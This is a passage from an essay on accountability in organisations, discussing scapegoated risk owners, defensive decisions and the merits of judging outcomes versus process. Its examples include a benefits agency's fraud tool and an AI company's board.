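A named risk owner may become a scapegoat. At TSB the chief information officer paid a fine, and readers of the news may have concluded that he alone caused the failure. An organisation can also choose a risk owner to take the blame, for example by appointing a head of responsible AI with a small staff and no power to delay anything. One way to check for this is to ask when the risk owner last refused a request from a more senior colleague, and what happened next.

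Naming one person to answer for a risk gives the forum somewhere to begin. It doesn't clear everyone else, so a forum that stops at the risk owner misuses the arrangement. If the director shows that she asked for two more caseworkers and the board refused, the forum should call the board.

People who expect blame may also protect themselves at the expense of the public. In a survey of 950 managers in German public administration, Florian Artinger, Sabrina Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer (2019) found that about a quarter of their most important decisions were defensive, meaning the managers had not chosen the option they thought best for the organisation. A risk owner who answers only for accidents will want to refuse every risk. The director of the benefits agency would suspend too many people if she answered only for fraud, and would hardly investigate anyone if she answered only for wrongful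 suspensions, so the board has to look at both numbers every time.

### Judging the outcome or the process

A forum can hold someone accountable for how things turned out or for how she decided. Victims care about outcomes, but outcomes can be a poor guide to the quality of a single decision. Suppose one manager tests a system carefully and accepts a 1 per cent chance of disaster in the coming year, while another tests nothing and accepts a 10 per cent chance. The chance that neither has a disaster is 0.99 × 0.90, or about 89 per cent, so a forum that looks only at outcomes will probably think equally well of both.

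Accountability for outcomes can also make people's judgement worse. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992) had students invest a company's money in a product, told them it had done badly, and asked how much more to invest. Students who expected to be judged on how they decided put less into the failing product than students who expected to be judged on the results. The second group seem to have been trying to justify their first decision. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates (1996) found that people gave better probability judgements when they had to answer for their procedure, but not when they had to answer for the outcome. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research on accountability and concluded that it improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions: people learn that they will have to explain themselves before they form an opinion, they don't know what the audience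 wants to hear, and the audience is well informed, interested in accuracy, and more interested in process than in outcomes.

Most of these experiments were short and had little at stake. A longer study suggests the opposite. Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for following good methods, and the gap grew over time. Those who answered for their methods were better at sharing what they knew, and combining the two kinds had some of the advantages of each.

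The forecasters made many predictions and soon learned whether each was right, so luck mattered less and they could correct their habits. Simonson and Staw's students had one bad result to defend. This may explain why the findings differ. If so, the right kind of accountability depends on how often results arrive. An AI company can't wait for several catastrophes to find out whether its head of research accepts sensible risks, so its board must examine how she decides, by reading the evidence and questioning her about it. A board that only checks whether she completed the forms will encourage the "paper safety" that Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod case.

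The benefits agency can use both. Thousands of claims pass through the tool each year, so the board can fairly judge the director's threshold by how many honest people lost their money and how much fraud the agency missed. A caseworker who suspends one claimant's benefits should answer for whether he read her payslips and had a reason, even if she turns out to be honest.
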